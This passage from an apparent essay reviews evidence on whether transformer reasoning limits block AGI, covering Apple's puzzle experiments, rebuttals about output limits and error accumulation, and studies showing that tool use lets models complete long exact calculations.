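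The arguments establish only that a model that has to answer in one pass cannot do a task that takes more operations than the pass contains and, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, cannot follow arbitrarily long chains of dependent steps. Once a model can write out its work and use tools, the only remaining limit is that it cannot finish a task that needs more computation than it gets, which is true of every system and every person.

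### Apple's puzzles

For evidence, Sikka and Sikka point to an experiment that Apple researchers published in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles that they could make harder step by step:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
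- In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces in a row have to swap sides by sliding and jumping.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own is present.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on all four puzzles, but at very different solution lengths.

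| Puzzle | Shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, n disks | 2ⁿ − 1 moves | From 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping, n pieces of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 moves | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing, n pairs | 11 crossings for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World, n blocks | Depends on the arrangement | About 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 |

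The reasoning models beat ordinary versions of the same models on puzzles of medium difficulty, but not on the easiest or hardest ones. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models might be facing "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

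### Output limits and impossible crossings

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment drafted largely by the AI model Claude Opus, identified an error in Shojaee and colleagues' River Crossing experiment. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the models had scored zero on unsolvable cases. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases. Their main result on this puzzle still holds, because accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, which can cross in 11 trips.

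Lawsen also argued that the models reached their output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks take some 41,000 tokens and 13 take 82,000, which is more than the models could write, so Shojaee and colleagues dropped the cases with more than 12 disks. But 8 disks take only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit. Lawsen attributes this to models choosing to cut long answers short, and one model did write that it was stopping to keep its answer from getting too long. This explanation does not fit the typical failure, because with 8 disks the models usually made their first wrong move around move 40 of 255.

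Models did much better when asked for a program that solves the puzzle. Lawsen tried this with four models on the 15-disk version, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the program is well known and probably in the training data. They compare using tools to answering a calculus exam with software, which gives the right answer without showing that the student understands integration. Their reply is fair if the aim is to measure how reliably a model can carry out a procedure in its own text, but an answer from a program counts as much as any other if the aim is to find out what AI systems can do.

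### Small slips in long chains

A model can still be reasoning when its accuracy suddenly collapses. If it gets each move right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it solves the Tower of Hanoi 73% of the time with 5 disks, 28% with 7, 8% with 8, and 0.003% with 10. The error rate per move stays constant, but each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests this explanation by asking models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle with shuffled labels, so that they could not recite a memorised solution. Accuracy fell along the curve expected if small random errors accumulate. Shojaee and colleagues object that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of tokens. But a model that always picks its most probable token can still pick a wrong one. Random errors do not explain the failures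 on River Crossing, because a model that got each crossing right 99% of the time would make 11 correct crossings in 90% of attempts. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few large examples of this puzzle in training.

Errors may also become more frequent as a chain grows. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), the error rate at step i is roughly

ε₀ + γi/L,

where ε₀ is the initial rate, γ measures how quickly attention to earlier steps weakens, and L is the number of steps over which the model can still use them well. The paper puts L in the hundreds, even though models can read around 100,000 tokens. To see what difference this makes, suppose the initial rate is 0.1%. If it stays there, a model completes 200 steps without error 82% of the time. If it rises by 0.01 percentage points with every step, the figure is about 11%.

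If a long history causes errors, a system can avoid them by starting afresh at every step. *LEAD* (2026) describes this approach, in which the model is given only the current position and returns one move and the new position. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues combined it with voting in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their system asked a language model for each move several times and solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. If errors are independent and each answer is right 99% of the time, a majority of 11 is wrong less than once in two billion moves, so the chance of any error in the solution is about 1 in 2,000. Voting would not correct a mistake that every copy of the model made.

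Long chains of steps can succeed without a design that repeats every step so heavily. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model carried out MD5, an algorithm that computes a short fingerprint of a file, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. MD5 is a demanding test because one wrong digit along the way normally makes the fingerprint wrong. The arithmetic still needed repeated attempts to be reliable.

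### Where newer models fail

Newer models still collapse when they work alone. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and four other models on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's. Accuracy often dropped by more than half once a puzzle passed a certain size. The researchers take this abruptness as a sign of brittle rules of thumb, because they would expect real algorithmic reasoning to deteriorate gradually. Yet they estimate the chance of success as pᴸ, where p is the accuracy of each step and L is the number of steps. When L grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle, this formula predicts an abrupt drop for any solver that makes occasional mistakes.

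Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, measured how much tools help. In their test, a hidden rule combines many small terms, each of which depends on three of twelve binary digits. The model receives the first g terms and 32 labelled examples, and has to find the next term. To do this, it must first work out what the known terms contribute to each label and cancel that contribution. For example, if three known terms contribute 1, 0 and 1, they cancel out, and the label comes from the unknown term alone. A random guess is right one time in 220.

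| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol alone | Claude Opus 4.8 alone | Sol running code | Opus running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

The last row leaves out four of Sol's attempts, which ended in server errors. With 255 known terms and 32 examples, there are 8,160 contributions to work out, and about half are automatically zero. A computer does this work instantly, but a solver that is 99.9% accurate on each of the other 4,000 or so would get them all right less than 2% of the time.

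Koplow and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came from writing the program or from running it. They let two small models solve one step with code, left the working program in view, and then disabled execution for the next step. Accuracy fell to 0.2% and 0.4%, no better than guessing, and three chances to revise the answer did not help. The models had the right method but could not carry it out reliably in text.

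Tools help less when a task cannot be reduced to a short exact calculation. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for three-dimensional worlds in which one event sets off the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra alone and Claude Fable 5.1 inside the coding tool Claude Code both fell to about a fifth of their initial scores by 13 steps. Astra declined least when it worked inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models could write programs, but they still had to decide what the programs should do, and small misjudgements about how objects interact could spoil everything that followed.

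As of late 2026, the length of an exact calculation seriously limits a model working in its own text, but hardly limits one that can run code. Long tasks remain difficult when a system has to make many judgements that depend on one another and has no simple way to check them.

### From one architecture to AGI

None of the expressivity theorems shows that transformers writing out intermediate steps can compute less than other computers. They show that a model may need time to work something out, as people do. Few people could track the ball through a thousand swaps read aloud in one go, but anyone patient could do it with a pencil. If some task did turn out to need a different design, engineers could build one, since the definition of AGI doesn't require a transformer.

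Trained models fall well short of what their architecture allows. Counting, for example, is in TC⁰, so the theorems give no reason to expect models to struggle with it. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) finds that models count the items in a list almost perfectly up to some length and then fail abruptly. One leading model could count up to 317 items. Another could count to 89 when the items were separated by commas, but only to 19 when they were separated by section signs. Among 77 models with a reasoning mode, the typical model counted no better with it on, although it wrote 224 times as many tokens. In theory, a model could count a list of any length by writing a running total, so these failures are evidence about training rather than architecture, and no theorem shows that better training couldn't fix them.

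A system built around a language model can do more than the model alone. The systems that proved long-standing conjectures in 2026 contained models that make mistakes in long calculations, but the systems could also search, run programs and check proofs. To argue that a limit on transformers also limits AGI, a critic would have to show that the limit still applies when the model can write notes, run code and query copies of itself. That argument would no longer be about transformers, and it would need the kind of general premises that earlier critics struggled to defend.

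A critic could instead argue that some human abilities consist of long chains of judgement that no program can take over. This is possible, and the results on simulated worlds give it some support. But people also lose track of long chains and rely on notes, colleagues and second attempts, so a machine could match them without completing a thousand steps unaided.
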